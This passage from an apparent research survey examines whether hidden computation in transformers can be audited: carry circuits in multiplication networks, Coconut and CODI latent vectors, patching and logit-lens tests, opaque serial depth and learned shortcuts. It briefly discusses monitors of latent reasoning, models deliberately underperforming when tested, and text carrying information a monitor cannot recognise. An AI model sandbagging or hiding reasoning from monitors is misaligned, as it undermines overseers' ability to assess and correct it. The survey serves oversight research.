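Small changes in layout matter even for a transformer that reads its input as a single line. Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026), in *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, trained six-layer networks on four-digit multiplication without written steps. The network got 1% of products right when the digits were next to each other, while the best of three runs reached 89% with a space between digits. They suggest that the space gives the network a free position to prepare the next digit.

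Satariyan and colleagues' network writes the highest digit first, so it needs the carries in advance. At the space before each answer digit, the hidden states lie on a ring, where position corresponds to the incoming carry. The researchers then ran a kind of test that Bai and colleagues did not. They replaced the hidden state at one space with the state from another multiplication, chosen to have a different carry but, in nearly all cases, the same column total. In 84% of cases, replacing the state after the fifth layer changed the thousands digit to the one the new carry implied.

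The same intervention worked only 15% of the time for the next digit to the left. The network first builds that carry at a neighbouring position and moves it later, and the researchers have not identified the heads that move it. Their test also can't distinguish the carry from ĉ, the column total plus the carry, because the paired multiplications had the same column totals.

There is causal evidence for something like ĉ in a network that never wrote out steps. For a network that did write them, the evidence for ĉ comes from probes and attention, and no single study has both kinds of evidence.

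### What remains unexplained

Bai and colleagues say they "partially" reverse-engineered their network. They don't explain how it multiplies single digits, how it gets from the stored products to ĉ, or how it extracts the last digit and the carry from the total. They are also unsure how the product of the two units digits reaches the hundreds column, and suggest two possible routes. That product has little effect on the hundreds digit, but it can decide whether a carry occurs, and an approximate procedure is most likely to fail on rare carries.

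Unlike the analysis of the one-layer addition network, their account also does not predict any errors. The multiplication network made no mistakes in its 1,000 test products, so there were none to compare with a prediction. It could still fail on some 240,000 of the 81 million pairs of four-digit numbers, but the network is small enough that an auditor could run them all.

That shortcut is impractical for GPT-2 Small and nine-digit numbers, because there are about 8 × 10¹⁷ pairs. The auditor would have to trace the procedure instead, which would be much harder than in the small network. The small network has eight attention heads and combines 16 products of single digits, while GPT-2 Small has 144 heads and a nine-digit multiplication needs 81 products.

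## Can steps be read from the vectors that replace written reasoning?

Unlike the multiplication networks, models trained with Coconut or CODI get extra passes before they answer. Each extra pass produces one latent vector, so an auditor at least knows where to look for the missing steps. Both methods use written solutions during training, which affects what the vectors contain.

### How Coconut replaces written steps

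Suppose a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each current member recruits 2 additional people. A written solution for the size of the team has three steps:

- 3 + 5 = 8
- 8 × 2 = 16
- 8 + 16 = 24

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced Coconut. After a marker that opens latent mode, the model's input continues with its own hidden states instead of written tokens:

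e(x₁), …, e(xᵢ), hᵢ, hᵢ₊₁, …

Here e(x) is the vector that normally represents token x, and hᵢ is the last layer's hidden state at position i. After a fixed number of these latent vectors, a second marker returns the model to ordinary text, in which it gives its answer.

Training resembles the stepwise internalisation of Deng and colleagues, except that latent vectors replace the deleted steps. The model first learns to write the whole solution. Training then replaces 3 + 5 = 8 with two latent vectors, and the model learns to continue with 8 × 2 = 16. Later stages replace the other steps, until six vectors stand between the question and the answer. The loss covers only the text that remains, so the vectors have to help the model produce that text, but they don't have to contain the number 8, although it is clearly useful.

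GPT-2 Small solved 34.1% of the grade-school word problems in GSM8k with Coconut, 42.9% with written steps and 16.5% when trained to answer directly. When Hao and colleagues trained it with all the latent vectors from the start and no written steps, it solved 14.4%. The latent vectors improved accuracy only when the model had first been trained on written solutions.

### How CODI learns from its own scratch-pad

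Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, train a single model in two roles at once. As teacher, it learns to write out the solution and the answer. As student, it produces six latent vectors and then the answer. The loss has three parts:

loss = α × teacher loss + β × student loss + γ × average over layers of |h_teacher − h_student|

The last part compares the teacher's and student's hidden states at one position, the colon in "The answer is:". The teacher has already processed the written steps, so its state there reflects them. The student has to reach a similar state using only the question and its own vectors.

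Shen and colleagues leave the final step out of the written solutions. In the team problem, the teacher's solution would include the steps that give 8 and 16, but not the one that gives 24. Otherwise the teacher could copy 24 from the last step, and its hidden state would contain little about the reasoning for the student to learn. Keeping the final step lowered GPT-2 Small's accuracy on GSM8k from 43.7%, close to the 44.1% they measured with written steps, to 31.7%.

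They also applied the logit lens to the vectors. On problems the model answered correctly, the expected intermediate results were among the top five tokens 97.1% of the time for problems with one intermediate result, 83.9% for those with two and 75.0% for those with three.

The vectors may contain more than these numbers. When Shen and colleagues trained GPT-2 to write the decoded results as its steps, it got 34.0% right, well below CODI's score. An auditor who reads off 8 and 16 could therefore miss information that helps the model answer.

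### Two values in six vectors

*Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?* (Dilgren and Wiegreffe, 2026) builds on a December 2025 experiment that used the team problem. The experimenters trained a CODI model based on Llama 3.2 1B, then tested it on 1,000 three-step problems, made by filling 20 templates with numbers from 1 to 10. In the team problem, the logit lens showed 8 at the third latent vector and 16 at the fifth. The same two positions held the intermediate results across the whole set. The final answer did not appear in the vectors, as expected of a model that never saw the last step written out.

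The intermediate results had high probability even on problems that the model got wrong, so an auditor who found the right values in the vectors couldn't conclude that the answer was right.

To find out whether the model used these values, the experimenters patched the third or fifth vector, replacing it with an average of vectors from other problems. Accuracy did not change if those problems had the same intermediate result, but it fell noticeably if they had a different one. Neither replacement affected accuracy at the other positions.

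They also checked whether the answer changed in the predicted way. If the fifth vector in the team problem held 18 instead of 16, the answer should become 8 + 18 = 26. Patching the fifth vector produced the predicted answer much more often than a random vector did, but not very often. The model could partly recompute the original value from the question, which was unchanged.

In a final test, the experimenters obscured the numbers in the question by averaging the model's hidden states over 50 versions of each template with different numbers, which kept the structure of the problem. The model then almost never answered correctly. Restoring the original latent vectors raised accuracy to about 20%, compared with 55% on intact questions. Vectors from other problems worked equally well if those problems had the same intermediate results, but otherwise did not improve accuracy.

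This is stronger evidence than Bai and colleagues have for the running value in their multiplication network, because the experimenters here changed the stored values and observed the effect on the answer. But the templates always needed exactly two intermediate results, which made it easy to find where the model kept them.

### Tasks where the vectors are unnecessary

Dilgren and Wiegreffe tested a wider range of models and tasks. They trained Coconut and CODI versions of GPT-2 Small and Llama 3.2 1B on GSM8k problems and on two sets of logic puzzles, PrOntoQA and ProsQA. In the puzzles, the model has to use made-up facts such as "Every kerpus is a yumpus" to work out which category something belongs to.

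Hao and colleagues used ProsQA to argue that latent vectors let a model explore several possibilities at once. In one puzzle about Alex, they made the model continue in words after one latent vector. It spread its probability over the four categories that Alex directly belonged to, giving the highest, 0.33, to "lempus". After two vectors, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which could be reached only through a category other than "lempus". They compared this to breadth-first search, which follows all branches in parallel instead of committing to one.

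Dilgren and Wiegreffe checked whether the models needed the vectors at all by inserting the end marker for latent mode early. For each question, they recorded how many vectors the model needed before its answer stopped changing. For models with a scratch-pad, they removed whole written steps instead.

| Share of steps or vectors needed for a settled answer | Written steps | Coconut | CODI |
|---|---|---|---|
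| GSM8k, GPT-2 Small | 99.3% | 69.0% | 53.6% |
| GSM8k, Llama 3.2 1B | 90.6% | 22.5% | 37.7% |
| ProsQA, GPT-2 Small | 97.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% |
| ProsQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 74.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |
| PrOntoQA, GPT-2 Small | 47.1% | 0.1% | 0.5% |
| PrOntoQA, Llama 3.2 1B | 54.7% | 0.0% | 0.7% |

On the logic puzzles, the latent models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors at all. They might still carry out some kind of search while reading the question, but the vectors can't be essential to it. The models may not need to search at all, because Dilgren and Wiegreffe found that choosing the category with the most subcategories at each branch solves every PrOntoQA puzzle. A model could do this by counting how often each name appears.

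Hao and colleagues' results already hinted at this. They trained one version of GPT-2 by gradually removing the written steps, as in Coconut, but without replacing them with latent vectors. It scored 95.5% on ProsQA, close to Coconut's 97.0% and far above the 76.7% of a model trained only on answers. Most of the improvement must have come from training on written steps.

### A control for the training data

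Because latent models see written solutions during training, comparing them with a model trained only on answers exaggerates what the vectors contribute. The December 2025 study controlled for this by training one model to answer directly, write out its steps or use latent vectors, depending on a marker in its input, so all three modes shared the same weights and training data. On GSM8k, its CODI model scored 36.7% when answering directly and 41.6% with vectors, a gain of about 5 points. The gain was nearly 25 points in the original comparison between separately trained models.

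Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained 12 such models. On the logic puzzles, using the vectors made a difference of at most 0.4 percentage points. The results for GSM8k were more surprising:

| Accuracy on GSM8k | Three-mode model, answering directly | Three-mode model, using vectors | Ordinary latent model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 Small | 22.4% | 22.1% | 33.1% |
| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 35.7% |
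| CODI, GPT-2 Small | 27.8% | 33.7% | 42.2% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B | 36.1% | 33.7% | 56.0% |

The vectors clearly helped in only one of the four three-mode models. But the three-mode models scored lower in either mode than the ordinary latent models, so learning all three modes seems to have made them worse at using vectors. The control shows that a model can get much of the benefit of written solutions without producing any vectors, but not that the ordinary latent models would do as well without theirs.

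*Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations* (Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues, 2026) tested that directly by removing all the vectors from ordinary latent models based on GPT-2. Accuracy on GSM8k fell from 35.7% to 7.7% for Coconut and from 41.8% to 25.6% for CODI, while accuracy on ProsQA, a set of logic puzzles, hardly changed. Looking for arithmetic steps in the vectors therefore makes sense, but a readable pattern on the logic puzzles would be weak evidence of how the model reached its answer. Dilgren and Wiegreffe restricted the rest of their study to GSM8k.

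### Searching backwards for a known solution

To look for steps on a large scale, Dilgren and Wiegreffe wrote a program that searches the vectors for a gold trace, a known correct sequence of steps. The program uses the logit lens to list the ten tokens closest to each vector. It starts with the final answer and searches earlier positions for the numbers that produced that answer, then for the numbers that produced those.

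One problem asks how long Carmen spent on 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The reference steps are 10 × 3 = 30, 5 × 8 = 40 and 30 + 40 = 70. In Coconut's GPT-2 model, the program found 3 and 10 at the first vector, 30 at the second, 5 and 8 at the fourth and 40 at the fifth.

Most problems have more than one valid solution, so the program accepted any of several gold traces. It found a complete trace for 65% to 93% of correct answers, depending on the model, and for 24% to 36% of wrong answers. As a control, Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for five traces from other problems and found at least one only 2% to 8% of the time.

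The range of 65% to 93% depends on a generous rule that let the program take numbers from the question as well as from the vectors. In a two-step problem, it might only have to find one intermediate result. When the program had to find every number in the vectors, Coconut's GPT-2 model still scored 65%, but the other three models scored 8% to 17%. Those three mostly store results and not the numbers that went into them, so an auditor can see that one of these models has reached 40, but not whether it multiplied 5 by 8 or got there some other way.

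The control is also fairly easy to beat, since the numbers in a trace from another problem will rarely appear in the question. Incorrect steps that used the question's own numbers would have been a harder test.

The program can report a complete gold trace even when the model seems to have followed a different one. In another problem, Bailey receives $5 a week for 8 weeks and ends up with $100, so she must have started with $60. Coconut's GPT-2 model added the $40 instead of subtracting it and answered 140. The program still reported the gold trace, because 40 was in the vectors and 60 was among the ten most likely tokens for the answer. The trace the model seems to have followed, ending in 100 + 40 = 140, was also present, more strongly than the gold trace.

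Longer solutions were harder to find. The success rate fell from 99% for two steps to 38% for five with Coconut's GPT-2 model, and from 85% to 20% with CODI's. Dilgren and Wiegreffe attribute this to the models' limited capacity, and they cite a study of repeated polynomial calculations in which CODI did not keep the intermediate results of longer chains. But their search may also miss some steps that are present. In one problem with a four-step gold trace, the model seemed to merge two additions into one (36 + 46 + 40 = 122), so the search did not find the separate subtotal. They therefore regard their figures as a lower bound.

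### Finding steps without a known solution

An auditor often has no gold trace, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe developed a second method that works forwards. It assumes the most likely whole number at each vector is the result of a step, then lists every calculation that could have produced it from numbers in the question or earlier vectors. To choose among these candidates, it changes a number in the question and checks whether the vector changes as each calculation predicts.

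They demonstrate it on a problem where Ali has 22 medals and Izzy has 5 fewer. Together they have a tenth of all the medals, and the question asks how many were given out. In CODI's Llama model, the top number at the third vector was 17. Two of the calculations that could produce 17 are 22 − 5 and 5 + 22 − 10.

| Change to the question | 22 − 5 predicts | 5 + 22 − 10 predicts | Number at the third vector |
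|---|---|---|---|
| 22 becomes 23 | 18 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 becomes 6 | 16 | 18 | 16 |
| 10 becomes 20 | 17 | 7 | 17 |

The results fit the subtraction every time and the longer calculation only once. The method then confirmed 22 + 17 = 39 at the fifth vector and 39 × 10 = 390 at the answer, although the last step passed only two of the three tests.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe applied the method to 460 GSM8k problems in which all the numbers were different and each was a single token. For Coconut's GPT-2 model, they found a verified solution for 93% of correct answers if each step had to pass one of three tests, 84% if it had to pass two and 67% if it had to pass all three. The strictest figure deserves the most weight because a wrong calculation can also pass one test, as 5 + 22 − 10 did in the medals example.

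The method verified solutions far less often when the model's answer was wrong, by up to 62 percentage points for Coconut's GPT-2 model. An auditor who doesn't know the right answer could therefore treat the lack of a verified solution as a warning sign.

That warning would be much less useful for Coconut's Llama model, where the share of verified solutions was up to 49 points lower than for GPT-2. For CODI, switching to the larger model changed the share by at most 8 points. One possible reason is that Coconut's Llama model may do more of its computation outside its vectors. In the early-stopping test, it needed only 22.5% of them on average to settle on an answer, the lowest share of any latent model on GSM8k.

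The forward method is weaker than patching in one respect. Changing the question shows that a vector follows a particular formula, which is much more than the logit lens can show by itself. But the change affects the whole network, so the answer could still come from a parallel calculation that doesn't use the vector. To rule that out, an auditor would have to change only the vector, as the December 2025 experimenters did.

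### Readable vectors that matter less

The causal studies of 2026 all found that arithmetic depends on the vectors more than other tasks do, but they reached different conclusions about whether the numbers that can be read from the vectors explain how the model works.

Aswal and colleagues are the most sceptical. They trained a control model with Coconut's gradual removal of steps, but instead of feeding hidden states back into the model, they used fixed tokens that were the same for every question. The logit lens found correct intermediate results at these positions more often than it did in CODI. Removing the tokens lowered the control model's GSM8k score by only 5 points, compared with 16 for CODI, so it relied less on these positions than CODI did, even though they were easier to read.

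The control model may have calculated those intermediate results, since it can still do some computation at each extra position. But the comparison shows that an auditor can't use the readability of a model's vectors to judge how much the model depends on them. Aswal and colleagues conclude that latent vectors are "hidden computation, not hidden explanation".

In *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026) take the opposite view, that latent vectors are faithful, compressed versions of written steps. They trained a linear map that could predict the hidden states of a written solution from the latent vectors. Small edits to an early vector, designed to favour a particular answer, also changed the model's answer in 21.5% to 24.1% of cases.

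However, removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so the model usually didn't need them to reach its answer. Transplanting the vectors from one problem into another changed 2.5% of answers, while transplanting a written solution changed 95%. The edits show that the vectors can influence the answer, but are weak evidence that the model normally gets its answer from steps stored in the vectors.

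Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, tested how the vectors affect one another by setting one at a time to zero and measuring how this changed the model's top answer at later positions. In models with written steps, each step mainly affected the next one. In latent models, the effects often skipped over several vectors, and in Coconut they often went straight from an early vector to the last.

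The model could still be following the textbook solution despite the skipping, because in the team problem the second and third steps both need the first result, 8. But written solutions to the same kind of problem looked much more like a chain, so an auditor shouldn't assume six vectors can be read in order like six lines of working.

Setting a single vector to zero changed around 10% to 20% of GSM8k answers in several models, and mostly under 10% of answers to commonsense questions. These figures may overstate how much the models need the information in each vector. In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) trained Qwen3-14B to choose chess moves using latent vectors. Replacing all of the vectors with one fixed vector, or with random noise of the same size, made no clear difference to how often the model chose a legal move, but replacing them with zeros cut the share of legal moves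 from 48% to 1%. After further training by reinforcement learning, zeros cut the share from 61% to 9%.

A meaningless vector did no harm, so the collapse can't have come from losing the vectors' content. The model probably just can't handle zeros as input. Kshirsagar concludes that latent reasoning had improved the model's weights during training and that the model did not use its vectors while playing. That conclusion may not hold for arithmetic, where swapping in a vector with a different intermediate result lowered accuracy.

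### What an auditor could use them for

An auditor may want to know whether a model reasoned its way to an answer or took it from somewhere else. Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026), in *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, added a user's guess to each question and tested whether a monitor could tell when the guess had changed the model's answer. They tested CODI, a CODI variant with a built-in decoder, and models with written reasoning, all of which they had first fine-tuned to rely on such hints.

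On maths problems, monitors trained on text decoded from the vectors did about as well as the best alternatives, and a copied answer is relatively easy to spot because the steps don't lead to it. On commonsense questions, where many arguments can support the same answer, monitors trained on the decoded text fell short of the best alternatives. A probe that read the model's hidden states at the answer worked most consistently across both tasks, whether the model reasoned in words or in vectors, so the vectors may not be the best thing to inspect in this kind of audit.

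### Why these vectors might be readable

Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that their encouraging results may be an artefact of training on gold traces. Coconut starts as a model that writes out its steps, and CODI keeps learning to write them throughout training. Either model could easily learn to store an intermediate result in a form close to the token for that number, which is what the logit lens detects.

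Aswal and colleagues' controls support this suspicion. GPT-2 showed almost no intermediate results before training on the problems. After training only on written solutions, without latent reasoning, it showed some of the same patterns as CODI.

Shen and colleagues also tried a student that learned only to match its hidden state to a separate teacher's, not to write steps. Its vectors decoded to nothing meaningful, but they may have contained few steps to find, since its accuracy was only 27.1%, compared with 43.7% for the full method. The Coconut model trained without written steps did no better than one that answered directly, so it can't settle the question either.

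The field still lacks a model that reasons well in latent vectors without having learned from written solutions. Such a model might come from reinforcement learning that rewards only correct answers, or from learning to use latent vectors during pretraining, before it sees any worked solutions written for the task. Its training would not particularly favor storing 8 in a form that resembles the token "8", so the logit lens could miss steps that were there. The emulator that Deng and colleagues built in 2023 is a discouraging precedent, because its readable steps turned to nonsense once training rewarded only the answer.

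## How much step-by-step reasoning fits inside, and what happens beyond that?

The longer a solution was, the less of it Dilgren and Wiegreffe could find in a model's latent vectors. They attribute this to the models' limited capacity. Any network of fixed size has such a limit. For large models, researchers can work out an upper bound from the architecture alone, and experiments on small networks show what happens as a calculation approaches the limit.

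### The longest path through a network

A network has a fixed number of layers per pass, so one with 26 layers can't carry out a million dependent steps before it writes a token, however wide its layers are. Width helps when steps can run in parallel. To add eight numbers, for example, a network can add four pairs at once, then two pairs of subtotals, then the last pair, which takes three rounds instead of seven. Whether a computation fits into a pass therefore depends much more on its longest chain of dependent steps than on its total number of steps.

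Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a number, the opaque serial depth that Greenblatt and his colleagues want developers to report. They break a network's computation into simple operations on at most two numbers, such as one addition or one multiplication, and count the longest chain that doesn't pass through anything a person can read. In an ordinary language model every written token counts as readable, so the longest unreadable chain is a single pass, and its depth grows in proportion to

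L × (log T + log D)

where L is the number of layers, T the number of tokens in the input and D the length of the hidden-state vector. The logarithms come from sums, which a network can do in pairs. By this count, Google's Gemma 3 1B has a depth of at most 4,490 and Gemma 3 27B a depth of at most 11,662. The larger model has about 27 times as many parameters but only 2.6 times the depth.

These are upper bounds, because there may be a shorter way to compute the same thing. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) allows more kinds of simple operation and finds more shortcuts, and it gives a total depth of 1,922 for the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B. Most of the depth comes from the sums inside matrix multiplications, and a single reasoning step may take several layers, so neither figure is a number of reasoning steps. A model can also skip steps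 by memorising results, such as 7 × 8 = 56.

A longer scratch-pad allows more serial computation, while no unreadable stretch is longer than one forward pass. Latent vectors allow the same extra computation, but if nobody can read them, the unreadable stretch is multiplied by the number of vectors. A row of dots adds no serial steps, because the dots are the same whatever the model has computed.

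Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether latent vectors count as readable, since the logit lens can sometimes decode them. This choice greatly affects the calculated opaque serial depth. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) calculates it for a Google model that drafts a whole block of text at once and revises it in up to 48 rounds. If the drafts and the vectors that accompany them are readable, the depth is at most 23,571, about 1.1 times that of a comparable ordinary model. If they aren't, the depth is roughly proportional to the number of rounds, usually 12 to 16. An auditor therefore can't use opaque serial depth to determine whether a model's internal reasoning is inspectable, because calculating the depth requires deciding that first.

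Sheffield and colleagues replace this judgement with a rule about training. Tokens count as readable if the model first learned them from human-readable material, developers haven't added new kinds of output, and the model hasn't been modified to treat them as another kind of data. Under this rule, stepwise internalisation doesn't change the depth, because it adds no layers. Depth limits how much reasoning a developer could move into a network, but it doesn't show how much is already there.

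### From full chains to late fragments

Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, gave a small CODI model longer and longer chains of dependent steps. The model had three layers and six latent vectors. Each problem starts with one number, then repeatedly multiplies by the next number and adds 1, keeping only the remainder after division by 50:

s₁ = x₁, and sₜ = sₜ₋₁ × xₜ + 1 (modulo 50)

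With the inputs 12, 7, 9 and 6, there are three steps:

- 12 × 7 + 1 = 85, which leaves 35
- 35 × 9 + 1 = 316, which leaves 16
- 16 × 6 + 1 = 97, which leaves 47

The intermediate values here are 35 and 16, which the model writes out only in its teacher role.

Two-step problems have one intermediate value, and the logit lens showed it at all six vectors. To test whether the model used that value, Liang and Pan swapped in hidden states from a problem with the same last number but a different intermediate value. Swapping the first vector changed the model's answer to the other problem's answer in 80.1% of cases, compared with 71.5% for the second vector and 0.5% for the fifth.

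The model seems to hold several copies of the value, so changing one late copy has little effect while the earlier ones remain. When Liang and Pan blocked the answer position from attending to any latent vector except the third, accuracy was still 94%. It fell to 3.8% when they blocked the third as well. An auditor who patched only the fifth vector might therefore wrongly conclude that the model ignores the value.

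On three-step problems, both intermediate values usually appeared, the first early in the sequence of vectors and the second near the end. In some training runs, only the second was visible. On problems with four or more steps, the vectors generally showed only the last one or two intermediate values, even on chains of 31 steps. Liang and Pan gave the model as many as 20 vectors, but this didn't reliably make more of the chain visible, so a shortage of passes can't be the whole explanation.

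Removing CODI's matching of hidden states made little difference to how readable the late values were. When the training on written steps was also removed, the late values no longer appeared reliably. This supports the suspicion that latent vectors are readable because the same model has learned to write the steps.

### Why a model can skip the early steps

Liang and Pan attribute this to some chains losing information about their earlier values. Suppose the last number in the example is 10 instead of 6. Then 16 × 10 + 1 = 161, which leaves a remainder of 11. Any other previous value that leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 5, such as 1, 6, 11 or 21, would also lead to 11, so the model can reach 11 without working out that the previous value was exactly 16.

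Multiplying by x modulo m merges the possible values in groups of size gcd(x, m), the largest number that divides both. With m = 50, values merge for 29 of the 49 possible multipliers. After enough such multiplications, the early inputs no longer affect the answer, so a model can ignore them. Modulo a prime number such as 41, no multiplier merges values, so every input affects the answer. Liang and Pan call the first kind of task compressible and the second incompressible.

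They trained the same small network in three ways and tested it on sequences of up to 32 numbers:

| Modulus | Steps written out | CODI | Direct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 (prime) | 100% | 8.7% | 5.4% |
| 43 (prime) | 28.7% | 8.6% | 5.3% |
| 45 = 3 × 3 × 5 | 100% | 67.1% | 39.9% |
| 46 = 2 × 23 | 93.6% | 16.7% | 5.9% |
| 48 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 × 3 | 100% | 91.1% | 45.6% |
| 50 = 2 × 5 × 5 | 100% | 44.0% | 25.8% |

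With prime moduli, even the late values disappeared from CODI's vectors, but the model mostly failed at these problems, so there was probably little reasoning to find. Its score modulo 41 was almost exactly what a model would get by solving only the sequences of one or two numbers and guessing the rest, about 8.5%. The result for 43 also calls for some caution, since the network did badly there even when it wrote its steps.

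The result for 46 fits this explanation, but it shows that a composite modulus is not enough to make a task easy. About half of the multipliers merge values modulo 46, slightly more than modulo 45, but all except one of them are even numbers that merge values only in pairs. After one such merge, only the remainder modulo 23 is left, and further even multipliers merge nothing more, so the early inputs still matter much as they do with a prime modulus. Modulo 45, factors of 3 and 5 accumulate until the early inputs no longer affect the result.

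Liang and Pan found the same pattern without any arithmetic. They gave the model chains of operations drawn from eight fixed lookup tables, each of which turned any of 50 states into another. The model showed a late fragment of long chains when some tables mapped different states to the same one, but not when none did.

The modulus of 48 is a harder case for an auditor than the primes, because CODI got 91% of its answers right. Liang and Pan report late fragments for composite moduli in general, so most of the steps in the longer chains were presumably not visible for 48. The missing values may never have been computed, or the model may have kept only the part of a value that still mattered, such as its remainder modulo 3, which a probe trained to find the exact value could miss.

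### When the premises are out of order

A model can also fail well before it runs out of layers if it learned a shortcut in training. In *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts*, Lin, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained a 12-layer GPT-2 from scratch on chains of up to five additions and subtractions modulo 23, such as a = 1 + 4, d = 5 − a, c = 1 + d. The model had to give the last value immediately.

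When the premises always came in the order of the calculation, the model got every problem of up to five steps right, 99% of those with six steps and nearly 90% of those with seven. Activation patching indicated that it worked step by step. When Lin and colleagues changed the numbers in the first two steps but kept the result of the second step the same, the effect of patching faded after the second step, as expected if the network passes on the result and not the original numbers. The model also failed completely when each token could attend only to its own step, and recovered once tokens could attend to the result of the step before.

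They then trained the same kind of model on premises in shuffled order. On five-step problems its accuracy fell to about 40%, even when the test premises were in order. Most of the failures had something in common. Take these two problems:

- a = 6 + 2, b = a − 3, c = 4 + b
- a = 6 + 2, b = 3 − a, c = 4 + b

In the first, a model can add up the numbers with their signs from the text, 6 + 2 − 3 + 4 = 9, without working out a or b. In the second, the 6 and the 2 both have to be subtracted, so the answer is 4 + 3 − 6 − 2 = −1, or 22 modulo 23, and the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The model got 92% of five-step problems right when no step subtracted a variable, 20% when one did and 4% when two did.

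The first model shows that 12 layers can fit seven steps when they come in a convenient order. When the premises are shuffled, the network must also find the next relevant equation at each step, which may take extra layers. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the second model lacked room or just learned an easier method. Either way, an auditor who knew about the shortcut could predict which problems the model would get wrong without examining its internals. In that respect, the shortcut is easier to check than many procedures whose intermediate values are visible.

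Lin and colleagues found similar failures in large models from 2024. GPT-4o's accuracy on three-step problems fell from nearly 100% to about 30% when both of the later steps subtracted a variable. It did better on nine-step problems that never subtracted a variable, so the number of steps was a poor guide to which problems it could solve without writing out the steps.

### How much training can move inside

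Even if a compressed calculation would fit, a model has to learn it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Chain Of Thought Compression*, analyse this for the task of finding whether a set of bits contains an odd number of ones. With written steps, a model only has to learn to combine two values at a time. If training hides one level of steps, it has to learn how four bits jointly determine a result, with no sign of progress from getting two of them right. In their simplified one-layer transformer, the amount of data needed to learn a dependency on r inputs grows roughly as

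m^(2(r − 1))

where m is the number of tokens in the context. With 16 tokens, going from two inputs to four multiplies the data needed by about 65,000.

The theory applies to steps that a model can't skip. Getting from "Louvre" to "Europe" is easier because the two words are directly associated, so a model can skip Paris and France. Training a model on the hidden steps can also help. When Li and colleagues trained latent vectors to match those steps, their model performed about as well as one that wrote everything out, and ran 54 times as fast. Bai and colleagues similarly got a network to multiply directly by teaching it the running total. Both methods required the trainers to know the missing steps.

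Long, varied reasoning is much harder to internalize. In *When Internalization Fails* (2026), Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues took two large models' reasoning on competition mathematics and progressively shortened it while training a model with 7 billion parameters. Gradual removal, which had worked well for multiplication, brought little benefit. When they instead cut the reasoning off after a fixed number of tokens, models wrote longer text after it, so some of the reasoning may have moved there.

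Small student models face the same difficulty with less capacity. In *Masked Distillation* (Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati, ICML 2026), a teacher with 4 billion parameters trains a student with half a billion on word problems and number puzzles. The student receives 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's reasoning, or all of it.

In their related study of masked self-distillation, Kalwar and colleagues tested partial removal on graph colouring. A Qwen3-4B student had scored only about 12% on this task when all the reasoning was removed. They also trained students to continue as if they had already written the first 30%, 50% or 70% of the reasoning. These students scored 96% to 98%, above the teacher's 92%, and wrote about 3,300 to 4,100 tokens, compared with about 6,000 for the teacher. A smaller 1.7-billion-parameter student, trained with a larger teacher, also scored far higher than it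 had with its own written reasoning.

Kalwar and colleagues conclude that the students internalised the missing part, and note that the students' reasoning seems to begin in the middle. If so, an auditor would see a scratch-pad without its opening. But thousands of tokens leave plenty of room to redo the missing work more concisely, and accuracy collapsed when there was no written reasoning at all. The results show that the teacher's reasoning was longer than necessary, but they are weaker evidence that the first 70% of it now happens inside the network.

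### What frontier models do without writing

Frontier models have learned to do a lot in one pass without any such training. In *Measuring no CoT math time horizon (single forward pass)*, Greenblatt had models answer easy mathematics problems immediately and estimated how long the problems that a model gets right half the time would take a human. For Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, this was 3.5 minutes. The figure had been doubling about every nine months, and would reach around nine minutes by the end of 2026 if that continued.

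The human times are Opus 4.5's own estimates, not measurements of people. Minutes of human work also aren't the same as serial steps, because a model may recall what a person has to calculate, or do several parts of the work at once.

Model depth has grown much more slowly. By Sheffield and colleagues' count, no open model that reasons in words has a depth above 17,000, and the figure has risen little in recent years. If closed models are similar, the growth in what they can do in one pass must come mostly from using their layers better.

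OpenAI's Astra may be a partial exception. After the decline in how well monitors could use its chain of thought, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that Astra's depth was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Sheffield and colleagues point out that the models just before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4, so Astra could still be two or three times as deep as those models. Some reports suggest that Astra uses a looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token. Running all the layers twice would double the depth without adding parameters. Sheffield and colleagues think greater depth may have contributed to the decline, but the cause is unclear.

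### What an auditor can rule out

Depth is useful mainly because a developer can calculate it before training starts. A proposal to add latent vectors or repeat layers would show up in the calculation while it is still easy to change. A low depth also supports Korbak and colleagues' argument that a long harmful plan has to pass through the chain of thought.

A model could still work on such a plan unnoticed if its text carried information that a reader doesn't recognise. Sheffield and colleagues count a chain of thought as readable even if training has garbled it, because otherwise nobody could calculate the depth in advance.

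Testing a model without a scratch-pad comes closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the result depends on the method. A model may perform below its ability when told to answer at once, or may underperform deliberately. Fine-tuning it on the task might overcome this, but might also teach it a new ability.

A sensible test would increase the number of dependent steps until accuracy fell to the level of guessing. The problems would have to resist shortcuts, for example by using a prime modulus or subtracting variables. Otherwise, the model could solve a long chain in a few steps, and the auditor would mistake this for long reasoning. The result would apply only to that kind of task and would need updating with every new model. Knowing the limit would also not make the reasoning below it readable. In Liang and Pan's model, the intermediate values were easiest to find on chains of two or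 three steps, which are also the easiest for an auditor to work out by hand.

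## How can an auditor tell a computed step from a trace of the question?

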